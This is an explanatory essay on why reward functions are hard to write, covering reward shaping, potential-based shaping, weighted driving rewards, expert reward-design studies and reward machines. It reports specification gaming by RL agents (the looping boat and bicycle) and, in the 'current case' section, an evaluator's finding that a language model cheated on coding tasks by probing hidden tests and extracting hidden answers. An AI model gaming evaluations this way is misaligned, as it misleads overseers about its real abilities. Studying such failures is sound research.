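# Why reward functions are hard to write for complex tasks, and how far temporal specifications help

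## Reward functions and the argument about writing them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns how to behave by acting and receiving numerical rewards. Researchers use it in areas such as robotics, games and simulated driving. The agent starts with a reward function rather than a description of its task. This function is a rule that gives the agent a number at each step, and the agent learns whatever behaviour collects the most reward over time. The physical world does not supply these numbers, so someone must program the reward function even for an agent that acts in the real world, as Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020) point out in *Reward Machines*. Programming it well is hard, and one line of research proposes that designers instead describe the task at a higher level and let software derive the rewards from that description.

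The example throughout is a small task from that research, in which an office robot must fetch coffee, bring it to an office and never step on the decorations on the floor. Toro Icarte and colleagues set the task on a grid of squares. The robot moves in the four compass directions, picks up coffee when it reaches the coffee's square, delivers it when it reaches the office, and breaks a decoration if it steps on one. One sentence is enough to explain the task to a person, so any difficulty in writing the reward function does not come from the task being unclear.

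### The decision process and the return

The usual mathematical model of such a situation is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states *S* (here, the robot's possible positions), a set of actions *A* (the four moves), transition probabilities *p*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) for reaching state *s*′ after taking action *a* in state *s*, a reward function *r*(*s*, *a*, *s*′), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state and the reward depend on the present state and action, but not on anything that happened earlier. The agent starts without knowing the transition probabilities or the reward function and has to discover both by acting.

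A policy is the agent's way of choosing: for each state, a probability for each action. Following a policy from some starting state produces a sequence of rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on, one per step. The return is their discounted sum:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The environment and the policy can both involve chance, so the agent maximises the expected value of G. A policy that achieves this maximum is optimal.

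The discount factor, γ, sets how much a later reward counts now. Course slides from Rose-Hulman (2020) describe an agent with γ = 0 as "myopic", since it maximises only the immediate reward. Suppose the robot receives 1 on delivery and nothing otherwise. With γ = 0.9, a delivery on the tenth step contributes 0.9⁹, or about 0.39, to the return, and a delivery on the twentieth step about 0.14. Discounting therefore favours faster delivery, even though the reward function doesn't mention speed. Designers usually choose γ, and the choice can change which behaviour is optimal.

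### What the designer wants and what the agent maximises

The task metric is the measure of success the designer cares about. For the office robot, it is 1 if the coffee reached the office and every decoration is intact, and 0 otherwise. The reward function is what the designer gives the agent, and it can differ from the task metric. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, observe that any score for behaviour ranks policies from best to worst, and that a different score will typically produce a different ranking. The task metric and the expected return may therefore rank the robot's policies differently. If the policy with the highest expected return is not the best one by the task metric, a better learning algorithm only finds the wrong policy more reliably.

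The office task is unusual in having a metric that fits on one line. For driving, Knox and colleagues list progress to the destination, time, collisions, obedience to the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passengers' experience and effects on everyone outside the car. A designer would have to quantify all of these and combine them into one number, and passengers, manufacturers, regulators and pedestrians might each want a different combination. Knox and colleagues also complain that teaching neglects the problem, noting that the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, by Sutton and Barto, has four paragraphs on designing a reward when no performance metric is known.

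Even with a clear metric, the designer must choose how often to reward the agent. A sparse reward is non-zero only at rare events such as success. The robot that receives 1 on delivery and 0 on every other step has a sparse reward, and it learns nothing about the task until it happens to reach the coffee and then the office without breaking anything. A dense reward gives feedback at most steps, for instance a little for each step closer to the coffee. Designers add rewards for intermediate progress, which is called reward shaping, so that the agent learns faster.

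Added rewards can also change which policy is optimal. Suppose the robot's state records whether it is carrying coffee, and the robot receives a reward of 1 for delivering the coffee, which ends the episode. To encourage delivery, the designer adds 0.05 for every step on which the robot carries the coffee. There is no time limit. With γ = 0.9, carrying the coffee forever is worth 0.05 / (1 − 0.9) = 0.5 and delivering it immediately is worth 1, so the optimal policy delivers. With γ = 0.99, carrying it forever is worth 5, so the optimal policy never delivers. Each reward looks sensible for a single step, but the discounted sum of the carrying rewards now exceeds the reward for delivery.

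With γ = 0.99, this reward function is invalid, meaning that its optimal behaviour does not do best on the task metric. Validity depends on the reward function, the environment and the discount factor, not on whether any particular agent manages to learn. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) tested validity on a grid task in which an agent must avoid hunger but can eat only when it is not thirsty. Their metric was the number of steps on which the agent was not hungry. They computed a near-optimal policy for a sparse reward that matched the metric, using value iteration, which works out the policy from full knowledge of the environment, without a learning agent. They did the same for the reward function and discount factor that a participant had submitted. They then ran each policy for 100 episodes and compared the undiscounted totals on the task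 metric. If the totals matched, the submitted reward was valid for that layout of the grid. If it was valid for all twelve placements of the food and water, they said that it encoded the task.

Because the test uses value iteration, it separates mistakes in the specification from failures of learning, which look the same to someone watching a robot behave badly. It also checks every layout, which catches reward functions that work only in the case the designer had in mind. However, the test needs a known task metric, and Booth and colleagues concede that stating one is hard in many cases. The driving problem as Knox and colleagues describe it has no such metric, so nobody could run the test on it.

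### The argument in three steps

Many tasks are hard for an agent to learn because even specialists cannot write a good reward function for them. Specifying a task by its high-level events and their order removes part of this difficulty, because the designer no longer has to assign a reward to each small step. However, such a specification is itself difficult to write, so some of the work shifts from designing rewards to writing the specification.

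Researchers complained about reward functions before the proposed remedy existed, and they still do after several years of progress in the field. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) described a designer who thinks of certain training scenarios and checks that the reward produces the right behaviour in them. The same reward then leads the agent astray in a new scenario, such as an unfamiliar type of terrain. The paper concluded that a written reward is best treated as evidence about what the designer wants, not as the definition of it. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) describes a trade-off between rewards that are easy to optimise but poorly aligned with the designer's intent and rewards that are well aligned but too sparse to learn from. Finding a workable point between them takes trial and error, which the paper calls laborious and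 error-prone even for experts. In support, it cites Booth and colleagues, who watched practitioners at work and found that many submitted invalid rewards. Many papers say in their introductions that reward design is error-prone even for experts, but the claim may rest on rather few observations of people.

In *LTL and Beyond*, Camacho, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2019) traced the difficulty more specifically to two causes. The first is that the state may not contain suitable variables for writing a reward. If the state is a camera image, "the robot is at the office" appears only as a pattern in the pixels, with no variable the programmer can refer to. The second is that a Markovian reward depends only on the current step, while many tasks concern what happened over a stretch of time. In their example, the reward is due only after the robot has opened a freezer door, taken something out and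 closed the door, in that order.

The office robot has the same problem when its state records only its position. Stepping onto the office square should earn 1 if the robot has already visited the coffee and 0 if it has not, but the state, action and next state are identical in both cases, so no function of those three inputs can return both numbers. *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics* (2026) states without qualification that reward functions over states and actions cannot capture tasks that depend on history. Camacho and colleagues say, more carefully, that the difficulty depends on how much information the state contains. A designer can always add a variable for "carrying coffee", as in the example of the 0.05 reward above. But for each new task, the designer must then work out which facts about the past the agent needs to remember and write the code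 that remembers them.

A higher-level specification removes this part of the difficulty, the bookkeeping. The designer names a few events (the robot is at the coffee, at the office, on a decoration) and says which sequences of them count as success. Here, the robot must reach the coffee and then the office, without ever being on a decoration. Such a temporal specification can be written as a formula in temporal logic or as a reward machine, a small automaton that tracks progress through the task and gives rewards accordingly. Camacho and colleagues show how software can translate several formal languages into reward machines. One of their more complex tasks, set in a grid world modelled on the game Minecraft, is to put gems in a bag while there are gems on the ground, deliver them to the shed when the bag is full, and fetch an empty bag. A person would find that instruction ordinary, but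 it would be awkward to write as a reward function over single steps because it contains a condition and a loop.

The more recent *Ground-Compose-Reinforce* (2025) repeats the claim, calling formal languages with temporal structure an "intuitive and expressive interface" for specifying tasks. But the claim applies to fewer tasks than the complaint about reward functions does. Temporal specifications suit a task such as the coffee delivery, where success depends on what happened and when. They help much less with the driving problem, where the designer has trouble deciding how much travel time a slightly higher risk of collision is worth. A temporal specification can forbid collisions, but it does not determine how to trade risk against travel time.

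Temporal specifications also depend on propositions, which are named statements about the world that are true or false at each step. *Ground-Compose-Reinforce* starts from a predefined set of them. *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics* notes that work on reward machines often assumes both the propositions and a labelling function, the program that decides from the agent's observations which of them are true. Camacho and colleagues make the same assumption and add that the programmer will have to select the vocabulary and, where necessary, construct the labelling function. On a grid, the function can look up the robot's square in a table, but with a camera it needs a detector for broken decorations, and the reward is then only as accurate as the detector. The first of the two causes that Camacho and colleagues diagnosed, the lack of anything suitable to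 write a reward in, therefore remains, and addressing it is now a separate task.

Researchers who want to automate that job describe it in stronger terms. According to Creus Castanver, Mohamed and colleagues (2025), in *ARM-FM*, the complexity of manual design by experts has in practice confined reward machines to task-specific applications. They propose having large pretrained models write the machines from descriptions in ordinary language. Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2026), in *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories*, say that specifying a reward machine and its labelling function by hand "can be a daunting task". They call the work labour-intensive and prone to errors that lead robots to behave in unintended ways, and they propose inferring both parts from records of an agent's behaviour. Both papers use the difficulty to motivate a new method, but their experiments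 test only the method and do not measure how often people make mistakes when writing reward machines.

All three steps can be tested, though by different means. Booth and colleagues' procedure can test the claim that specialists write bad rewards wherever the task metric is known. It involves collecting the rewards, computing what each one makes optimal, and counting the failures. Which history-dependent rewards a finite automaton can represent is a mathematical question, answered by a proof. Training runs can establish whether agents learn faster or better from a temporal specification than from an ordinary reward function. None of these tests shows whether people make fewer mistakes with formulas and automata than with numbers. That requires an experiment in which people write both, and the words "intuitive" in *Ground-Compose-Reinforce* and "daunting" in Shehab and colleagues' paper imply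 opposite predictions about its result.

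## Why an accurate reward is hard to learn from and a helpful one is easily wrong

The office robot's sparse reward is accurate because the robot can earn it only by doing the task, but the robot has to succeed by accident before it can learn anything. Designers add shaping rewards to speed up learning, and these additions introduce many errors. In *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Roy (2024) attributes the difficulty of writing rewards partly to this sparsity and partly to the many aspects of behaviour that a designer cares about at once. Combining several aims into one number also causes errors, even when the agent gets plenty of feedback.

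### How long random exploration takes

Suppose that only one sequence of ten moves completes the task and that each attempt lasts ten moves. An untrained robot picks among its four moves at random, so the chance that it picks correctly ten times in a row is

(1/4)¹⁰ = 1/1,048,576,

or about one in a million. On average the robot needs about a million attempts, or ten million moves, to see its first reward. After that many attempts there is still a 37% chance that it has seen none. Every further required move multiplies the average by four, so a task of fifteen moves takes about a billion attempts.

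Many tasks can be completed in more ways than this one. If the robot only has to cross an open floor to a square five steps east and five steps north, 252 different ten-move routes lead there, and the chance of success rises to about 1 in 4,200. Longer attempts also help, because the robot can recover from a wrong move. Walls, decorations and a required order of visits rule out routes and lower the chance again.

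Until the first success, every attempt has a return of 0. An attempt that ended one square short of the office scores the same as one in which the robot stayed in a corner, so the learning algorithm favors neither. Subtracting 1 for every move doesn't solve this, since every failed attempt then scores −10.

### Bonuses for progress

Extra rewards for moving in the right direction can speed up learning, but they can also let an agent earn more by never reaching the goal. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a set of slides on a 1999 paper of the same name, illustrates this with a corridor that has four positions and a goal at the right-hand end. Each move along the corridor earns −1, and the final move into the goal earns 100. The designer then adds 3 for every move to the right along the corridor. A move to the right now earns 2 and a move to the left still earns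 −1, so stepping right and then back left earns 1 in total. Going straight to the goal earns 2 + 2 + 2 + 100 = 106. Without discounting, 107 trips back and forth earn more than that, and the agent can continue indefinitely.

As with the reward for carrying coffee, the discount factor determines whether looping is worth more than going straight to the goal. With γ = 0.99, stepping back and forth forever is worth about 51 and going straight to the goal about 103, so the bonus does no harm. With γ = 0.999, the loop is worth about 501 and the goal only about 106.

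Randløv and Alstrøm met this problem in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998), when they trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away. The agent rode in circles around the starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. On each circle it collected rewards while heading towards the goal and lost nothing while heading away.

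*Faulty reward functions in the wild* (Clark and Amodei, OpenAI, 2016) describes the best-known case, an agent trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the route and not for progress around the course. The agent learned to circle in a lagoon and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet it scored 20% higher on average than human players. The researchers had assumed that the score would reflect the informal goal of finishing the race. DeepMind (2020) treats the points for targets as a shaping reward that changed the optimal policy.

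Researchers call such behaviour specification gaming, or reward hacking. The agent scores highly on the written objective, which for the boat was the game's score, without doing what the designer intended.

Bonuses for progress can also go wrong without creating a loop. In *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, Bradley Knox compares several rewards for a simple grid. A reward of 1 for each move towards the goal and 0 otherwise gives the agent a reason never to arrive. A reward of 0 for a move towards the goal and −1 for any other move sends the agent straight there, but it depends on the designer's belief about which moves lead to the goal. If that belief is wrong, or someone moves the goal, the agent follows the wrong directions. A reward of −1 for every step until the goal avoids both problems, though the agent again faces a long search before it first succeeds.

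### Shaping that preserves the optimal policy

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of bonus that cannot create such loops. The designer assigns each state *s* a number Φ(*s*), called its potential, which should be higher for states closer to success. For a move from *s* to *s*′, the agent receives its ordinary reward plus

F(*s*, *s*′) = γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*).

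Without discounting, moving to a state of higher potential gives a bonus equal to the increase in potential, and moving back subtracts the same amount. The total bonus over any round trip is therefore zero.

With discounting, the result follows from adding up the bonuses over an episode. If the agent passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on up to a final state s_T, the discounted sum is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

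The first bracket contributes γΦ(s₁) and the second contributes −γΦ(s₁), so they cancel. The same happens to γ²Φ(s₂) and every later term except the last. A sum that collapses like this is a telescoping sum, and what remains is

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

If the designer gives every final state a potential of 0, the first term disappears. It also disappears in a task that never ends if γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, because γᵀ approaches 0. The new return is then G − Φ(s₀), where G is the return without the bonus. The policy doesn't affect the starting state, so every policy's return changes by the same amount and their ranking stays the same. The same argument works from any state, so near-optimal policies also remain near-optimal, as Klassen points out.

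In the corridor, potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 for the four positions and 9 for the goal give the same bonus of 3 for each move to the right, but a move to the left now subtracts an extra 3 from the reward. Without discounting, the totals are as follows.

| Reward | One step right and back left | Straight to the goal |
|---|---|---|
| No bonus | −2 | 97 |
| 3 for each move right | +1 | 106 |
| Potential-based bonus | −2 | 106 |

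The goal's potential here is 9 instead of 0. This is harmless because the corridor has only one ending and no discounting, so every route to the goal gains the same 9. In the office task, an episode might end with a delivery or with a broken decoration. If the designer gave the broken-decoration ending a high potential because it is close to the office, the robot would earn a bonus for breaking the decoration.

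Ng and colleagues also proved a partial converse, that any other added reward may lead to suboptimal policies unless the designer knows more about the environment. With that knowledge, a designer can sometimes use another bonus safely, as in the corridor at γ = 0.99. According to *Reward Shaping*, a chapter of online notes on the mathematics, Porteus had already described transformations of this kind in 1975, and Devlin and Kudenko extended the result in 2012 to potentials that change over time.

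### What the potential asks of the designer

The theorem guarantees that the bonus doesn't change which policy is optimal, but whether it speeds up learning depends on Φ. The ideal potential for a state is the highest expected return the agent can achieve from there. With this potential, the best move in every state has an expected immediate reward of 0 and any worse move has a negative one. The agent then needs to look only one step ahead, but a designer who knew these values would already have solved the task.

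In practice the designer has to estimate them. Klassen describes a grid from the 1999 paper on which each step costs 1 and a move succeeds 80% of the time, going in a random direction otherwise. The potential there is minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8, roughly the number of steps the agent still needs. In a harder version, the agent must collect four numbered flags in order before it goes to the goal. The potential is then

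Φ(*s*) = −*t*(5 − *n* − 0.5)/5,

where *n* is the number of flags already collected and *t* is an estimate of the steps needed to reach the goal directly. Each flag raises the potential by a fifth of *t*. To use this formula, the designer must know the subgoals and their order, estimate *t* and add the flag count to the state. This is the same bookkeeping that the office robot needs for its coffee, and later researchers compute such potentials automatically from a reward machine.

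A poor potential can slow learning considerably. If the office robot's potential is its closeness to the office, the bonus encourages it to go there before it has any coffee. The optimal policy is still to fetch the coffee first, but the robot may take longer to discover this than without the bonus. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* explains why the effect is limited. Many algorithms keep an estimate of the return for each action in each state. If one agent has the potential added to its initial estimates and another receives the bonus instead, both make the same updates throughout learning. The potential therefore acts as an initial guess that experience corrects.

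This equivalence also fits the advice in Sutton and Barto's textbook, which Knox and colleagues cite, to put knowledge about good behaviour into the initial policy or initial values rather than the reward. Knox cautions that people often overlook the theorem's assumptions. One is that the agent stores a separate value for each state, whereas modern agents use a neural network.

Few designers of driving rewards used the method, although the theorem was about two decades old when their papers appeared. Knox and colleagues judged that 13 of the 19 papers they reviewed used shaping, for instance by rewarding the car for staying near the centre of its lane or penalising it for changing lanes. A penalty for changing lanes discourages the car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. Knox reports that none of the eight papers with shaping that the team examined most closely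 used a recognised safe method or discussed whether its shaping was safe.

### Weighted sums and exchange rates

Potential-based shaping preserves the optimal policy of the designer's original reward, even if that reward is wrong. When a task has several aims, the original reward is usually a weighted sum. In a typical example, *Deep Reinforcement-Learning-based Driving Policy for Autonomous Road Vehicles* (2019), the car's reward at each step is the negative weighted sum of penalties for collision danger, deviation from the desired speed, lane changes and acceleration. The weights determine how much of one aim the agent should give up for another, whether or not the designer thought of them that way.

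A reward for a whole trip might give 1 point for each minute saved, −0.2 for each hard braking and −50 for a collision. The designer may have chosen 50 because it looked large next to 1. One collision then counts as much as 50 minutes or 250 hard brakings. A more aggressive driving style that saves two minutes per trip without any extra hard braking increases the expected return as long as it raises the chance of a collision by less than 2/50, or 4 percentage points. An agent that maximises this reward will therefore accept almost one additional collision in every 25 trips to save those two minutes.

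A much larger penalty causes a different problem. Suppose that completing a trip earns 10 points, a collision loses 1,000,000, and even careful driving leads to a collision once in 50,000 trips. The expected penalty is then 20 points per trip, so the optimal policy is to stay parked. Knox also mentions that some training methods clip rewards to a fixed range. If that range is −1 to 1, a collision penalty of 1,000,000 is reduced to 1, the same size as a reward of 1 for arriving.

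Ranking the outcomes correctly is not enough either. In one of Knox's examples, a successful drive has a return of 10, staying parked 0 and a crash −50, which matches how people would rank them. A policy that succeeds 90% of the time and crashes 10% of the time has an expected return of 4, so by this reward it is better than staying parked. The two options become equal only when the chance of a crash reaches one in six, a probability that Knox and colleagues call the indifference point. They convert it into kilometres per collision to compare it with the records of human drivers.

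Seven of the nine published rewards that allowed an even simpler test failed it by giving a higher return to a drive that crashes halfway to its destination than to a car that stays parked. Knox illustrates how this happens with a car that gets 1 for each of four steps of progress and then −1 for crashing. Its return is 3, and the parked car's is 0. A real example in his slides, by Min and colleagues (2019), subtracts 10 for a collision and adds up to 1 per step for speed, so ten steps at the top speed of 80 km/h offset a crash.

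### Imperfect rewards and more capable agents

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* shows mathematically that there is little general basis for expecting an approximately correct reward to produce approximately correct behaviour. It defines two rewards as unhackable if raising the expected return on one never lowers it on the other. If the agent can choose any policy, including random ones, two rewards that rank policies differently can be unhackable only if one of them is constant, and so gives no guidance. This is because expected return is a linear function of how often the agent takes each action in each state, and when two such functions differ, some change in behaviour normally raises one and lowers the other. The result is weaker for restricted sets of policies, where useful unhackable pairs exist, and it does not establish that a learning agent will find the harmful change.

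In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) investigated when agents find and exploit flaws in a reward. They wrote nine flawed rewards, which they called proxies, for four simulations (road traffic, the response to COVID, insulin dosing and the Atari game Riverraid). Some proxies gave the right aims the wrong weights. Others replaced an aim with a different measure of the same thing, or measured it over too small an area. They trained agents on each proxy, scored them on the true reward, and varied the size of the agents' neural networks by a factor of between 100 and 10,000.

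For five of the nine proxies, the true reward fell as the networks grew, and in four of those cases it fell suddenly. In the clearest example, the agent controls cars joining a highway from a side road. The true aim was to reduce the average journey time, but the proxy rewarded a high average speed. Smaller networks learned to merge, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Larger ones stopped their cars before the junction so that the cars on the highway never had to brake. This raised the average speed because there were more cars on the highway, but the stopped cars never got onto it. Someone who had tested only the small networks would have seen no sign of a problem.

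Pan and colleagues wrote the flawed rewards themselves, so five out of nine is not an estimate of how often designers go wrong. The results also vary by type of mistake. Larger networks earned lower true reward with one of the four proxies that had wrong weights and with three of the four that substituted a different measure. In Riverraid, rewarding the plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible also improved the game score, because agents that flew better passed more checkpoints, but some agents exploited a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level.

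Whether the insulin result is a failure depends on whose aims are used to judge it. Larger networks reduced the patient's medical risk but used more insulin, and the researchers counted this as a failure because they had defined the true reward as the patient's expected cost. A patient who cared more about safety than money might have preferred a larger network's treatment.

### A current case

The agents in those simulations were small, but specification gaming also affects the most advanced language models. METR (2026), an independent evaluator of AI models, reported in June that it could not robustly measure the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated so often. The 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that a model completes half the time (Transformer, *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*). METR's test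 consists of more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

METR defines cheating as improving the score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. Some of GPT-5.6 Sol's intermediate submissions included code designed to reveal a task's hidden tests. In another task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same agent software, although it believes the prompts and task wording also affect the rate.

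The estimate depends heavily on how METR scores these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | more than 270 hours | not given |

Under the usual rule, the model is roughly level with the older Claude Opus 4.6, according to Transformer. If cheating counts as success, the estimate goes far beyond the range in which METR considers its tasks reliable. Discarding the cheating attempts leaves no data for several of the long tasks that most affect the estimate. METR endorses none of the three figures. It judges from other benchmark results from OpenAI and the long-term trend that the model is not significantly beyond the state of the art. OpenAI had the right to review and approve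 the post before publication, but METR says it did not change any conclusions as a result.

The scores in METR's test measured a finished model and were not used as rewards to train it, so the case does not show what in its training led to the cheating. As in the boat race, though, a written score stood in for what the evaluators wanted to know. METR could find where the two differed only by checking how the model had reached its answers.

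## How experts write rewards and how often they fail

Most designers write reward functions by trial and error. They write one, train an agent, watch how it behaves, change the numbers and train again. When Booth and colleagues surveyed 24 expert practitioners, 92% had designed their latest reward this way. Knox and colleagues asked the researchers behind eight papers on autonomous driving, and all had adjusted their reward's terms or weights until the agent learned a policy they were satisfied with.

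A designer who works like this sees only how one algorithm behaves in the scenarios tried so far, so the reward can look finished and still be wrong for other algorithms or scenarios. Booth and colleagues set out to measure how often that happens.

### Thirty participants and one small grid

Booth and colleagues recruited 30 people from four US research universities: one postdoctoral researcher, 17 PhD students, five master's students and seven advanced undergraduates. All had done research with reinforcement learning or passed a course that covered it in depth. Each had an hour to choose a reward function, a learning algorithm and its settings for Hungry Thirsty, the grid task in which the agent can eat only when it is not thirsty. They thought aloud as they worked. Each received $40, plus $10 if the agent trained from their submission was among the ten best.

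The reward in this task consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. The task metric can be written in the same format, with 0 for the two hungry states and 1 for the other two, and every available algorithm could learn from it. Participants could have used the metric as their reward, but 97% shaped the reward instead, and on average they tried 4.1 different versions.

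Sixteen of the 30 participants (53%) submitted a reward that was invalid in at least one layout of the grid. More rewards failed when food and water were farther apart: 25 were valid with the two in adjacent corners, but only 14 with them in opposite corners. The first 12 participants worked on a six-by-six grid, where food and water can be 16 steps apart, and eight of them failed. After seeing them struggle, the researchers cut the grid to four by four, where the longest distance is nine steps, and eight of the remaining 18 failed.

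Eleven of the 16 invalid rewards therefore worked in the easier layouts, and some participants may never have seen theirs fail. The software placed the food and water at random each time someone trained a new agent. Four of the 12 possible placements put them in opposite corners, so a person who trained only three agents had about a 30% chance of never getting one of these harder layouts.

### The reward written by participant P25

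Most participants (83%) chose their numbers by ranking how good each state is. The participant known as P25 reasoned that being neither hungry nor thirsty is best, that being both is worst, and that it matters more not to be thirsty than not to be hungry. The result was this reward:

| State | P25's reward | Task metric |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | −1.0 | 0 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0.3 | 0 |
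| Thirsty, not hungry | −0.35 | 1 |
| Neither | 1.0 | 1 |

Booth and colleagues report that the optimal policy for this reward is to keep drinking water indefinitely. They do not show the calculation, so the arithmetic that follows is a rough reconstruction. It ignores discounting and assumes the food is nine steps from the water, the longest distance on the smaller grid. P25 presumably used that grid.

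An agent that stands at the water and drinks is always hungry but rarely thirsty. It receives a reward of 0.3 on each step when it isn't thirsty. If thirst returns on one step in ten even while the agent drinks, its average reward per step is 0.9 × 0.3 − 0.1 × 1.0 = 0.17.

The agent could instead walk to the food, eat until it becomes thirsty and walk back. It becomes thirsty with probability 0.1 on each step, so after it starts eating, it can expect about nine steps on which it is neither hungry nor thirsty.

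| Part of the trip | Steps | Reward per step | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking to the food, not thirsty | 9 | 0.3 | 2.7 |
| First bite, still hungry | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Eating, neither hungry nor thirsty | 9 | 1.0 | 9.0 |
| Thirst strikes | 1 | −0.35 | −0.35 |
| Rest of the way back and first drink | 9 | −1.0 | −9.0 |
| Whole trip | 29 | about 0.09 | 2.65 |

Even this successful trip earns less per step than drinking. The agent has only a 39% chance (0.9⁹) of reaching the food without becoming thirsty, and it cannot eat while thirsty. If it turns back whenever it becomes thirsty on the way, it averages about −0.08 per step over many trips.

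With the food three steps from the water, the same average over many trips is about 0.32 per step, which is more than drinking earns whether thirst can return at the water (0.17) or not (0.3). P25's reward would therefore produce the intended behaviour in this layout but an agent that never eats in the distant one. P25 meant the −1.0 to mark the worst state, but in the distant layout the agent receives it on almost every step of the way back. Another participant, P5, noticed this effect and revised the reward because of it.

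Only 30% of participants remarked that rewards accumulate or that it matters how often the agent visits a state. Booth and colleagues consider this oversight the main cause of the invalid rewards. Participants who noticed the problem did not always avoid it. P23 warned against a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty, yet P23's reward gave 0.5 for that state and was invalid when food and water were in opposite corners.

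The 53% is a rough figure even for this task. With 30 participants, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 36% to 70%. Most participants were students with an hour for the task, and the bonus depended on how well the trained agent performed, so they had little reason to worry about rare layouts. The test was also strict, since a reward counted as invalid whether it made the agent miss a few meals or starve.

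The study's task was also easier than usual because participants had only four numbers to choose, a metric they could have copied and an agent that needed no extra help. Designers of real systems rarely have any of these advantages, though they do have more than an hour to work. Booth and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one domain, so the failure rate may be quite different elsewhere. But the habit of judging states one at a time could cause trouble in any task where rewards add up.

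### Rewards that suit one algorithm

A reward function can be valid but work well only with the algorithm the designer used to tune it. Booth and colleagues call this overfitting, by analogy with a model that fits its training data but not new data. An overfitted reward function does better than some alternative under the conditions the designer tested, but worse than that alternative across a wider range of conditions.

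To see how common this could be, they let each of the four Hungry Thirsty rewards take one of nine values between −1 and 1, then discarded the obviously wrong combinations, which left 5,196 reward functions. For each one, they trained ten agents with Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates the return of every action in every state. They ranked the reward functions by the number of steps on which the agents were not hungry. Then they changed one setting, retrained all the agents and compared the new ranking with the first.

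They also compared Q-learning with three algorithms that use neural networks (PPO, A2C and DDQN). Training these takes longer, so they used only 107 reward functions, all written by participants and valid in the easy layouts. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated rankings and −1 for reversed rankings.

| Settings compared | Reward functions | Kendall's tau |
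|---|---|---|
| Discount factor 0.99 and 0.8 | 5,196 | 0.07 |
| Discount factor 0.99 and 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.04 |
| Discount factor 0.8 and 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.12 |
| Learning rate 0.25 and 0.05 | 5,196 | 0.11 |
| PPO and A2C | 107 | 0.25 |
| PPO and Q-learning | 107 | 0.13 |
| The other four pairs of algorithms | 107 | −0.08 to −0.01 |

Leaving ties aside, a tau of 0.07 means that if one reward function beats another at a discount factor of 0.99, it has only about a 53% chance of beating it at 0.8. Changing the discount factor can have a large effect. Agents trained on the reward [−1, −1, −1, 0.1], with the states in the same order as in P25's table, were free of hunger on roughly 3% of steps at 0.99 and 24% at 0.8.

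Overfitting in the ordinary sense explains only part of this. Changing the discount factor can turn a valid reward into an invalid one, as it did for the coffee robot. Changing the learning rate, which sets how far each experience shifts the agent's estimates, cannot do that, yet the correlation across learning rates was still only 0.11. Chance also lowers the correlations, because averages over ten agents are noisy. In one extreme case, a reward function scored 232,055 with DDQN and 107 with A2C. When the researchers repeated the comparison with 30 new agents each, the averages were closer to 139,000 and 15,000, still a large gap.

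Of the 22 participants who tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid in the easy layouts, 15 (68%) had earlier written a reward that did clearly better than their final one with at least one of three standard algorithms. One participant, P20, discarded a reward that scored 138,092 with DDQN and submitted one that scored 1,031.

"Clearly better" meant a lead of 20,000 hunger-free steps over 5,000 episodes, an average of only four steps per 200-step episode. There were several chances to find such a lead for each participant, because the test covered several earlier versions of the reward and three algorithms. The researchers also set aside the algorithm each participant had chosen, so the test does not show that the final reward was better under that person's settings. The 68% is therefore weaker evidence than the 53%.

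Overfitting matters to researchers because they often compare algorithms on a shared reward function, which favors any algorithm that was used to tune it. Booth and colleagues recommend writing two rewards, one that defines the task and one that helps a particular algorithm learn it. For both PPO and A2C, the best of the 107 reward functions was the plain task metric.

### Published rewards for driving

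The driving review by Knox and colleagues covers people with more experience and time. They collected 19 papers, including all those on reinforcement learning for driving that they could find at the leading robotics and machine-learning venues, and studied ten closely. Only one of the ten fully described its reward function, discount factor, time step and the conditions that end an episode. The reviewers had to write to the authors for the other nine.

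Seven of the nine rewards the reviewers could test gave a crash a higher return than a parked car, and the other two still tolerated a great deal of risk. The reviewers measured this tolerance by the indifference point, the number of kilometres per collision at which driving and staying parked have the same return. If, for example, a reward reaches this point at one crash in every six 10 km trips, and crashes happen halfway through a trip, the car covers five full trips and half of another per crash, or 55 km. This reward gives any policy that drives further than that between crashes a higher return than staying parked.

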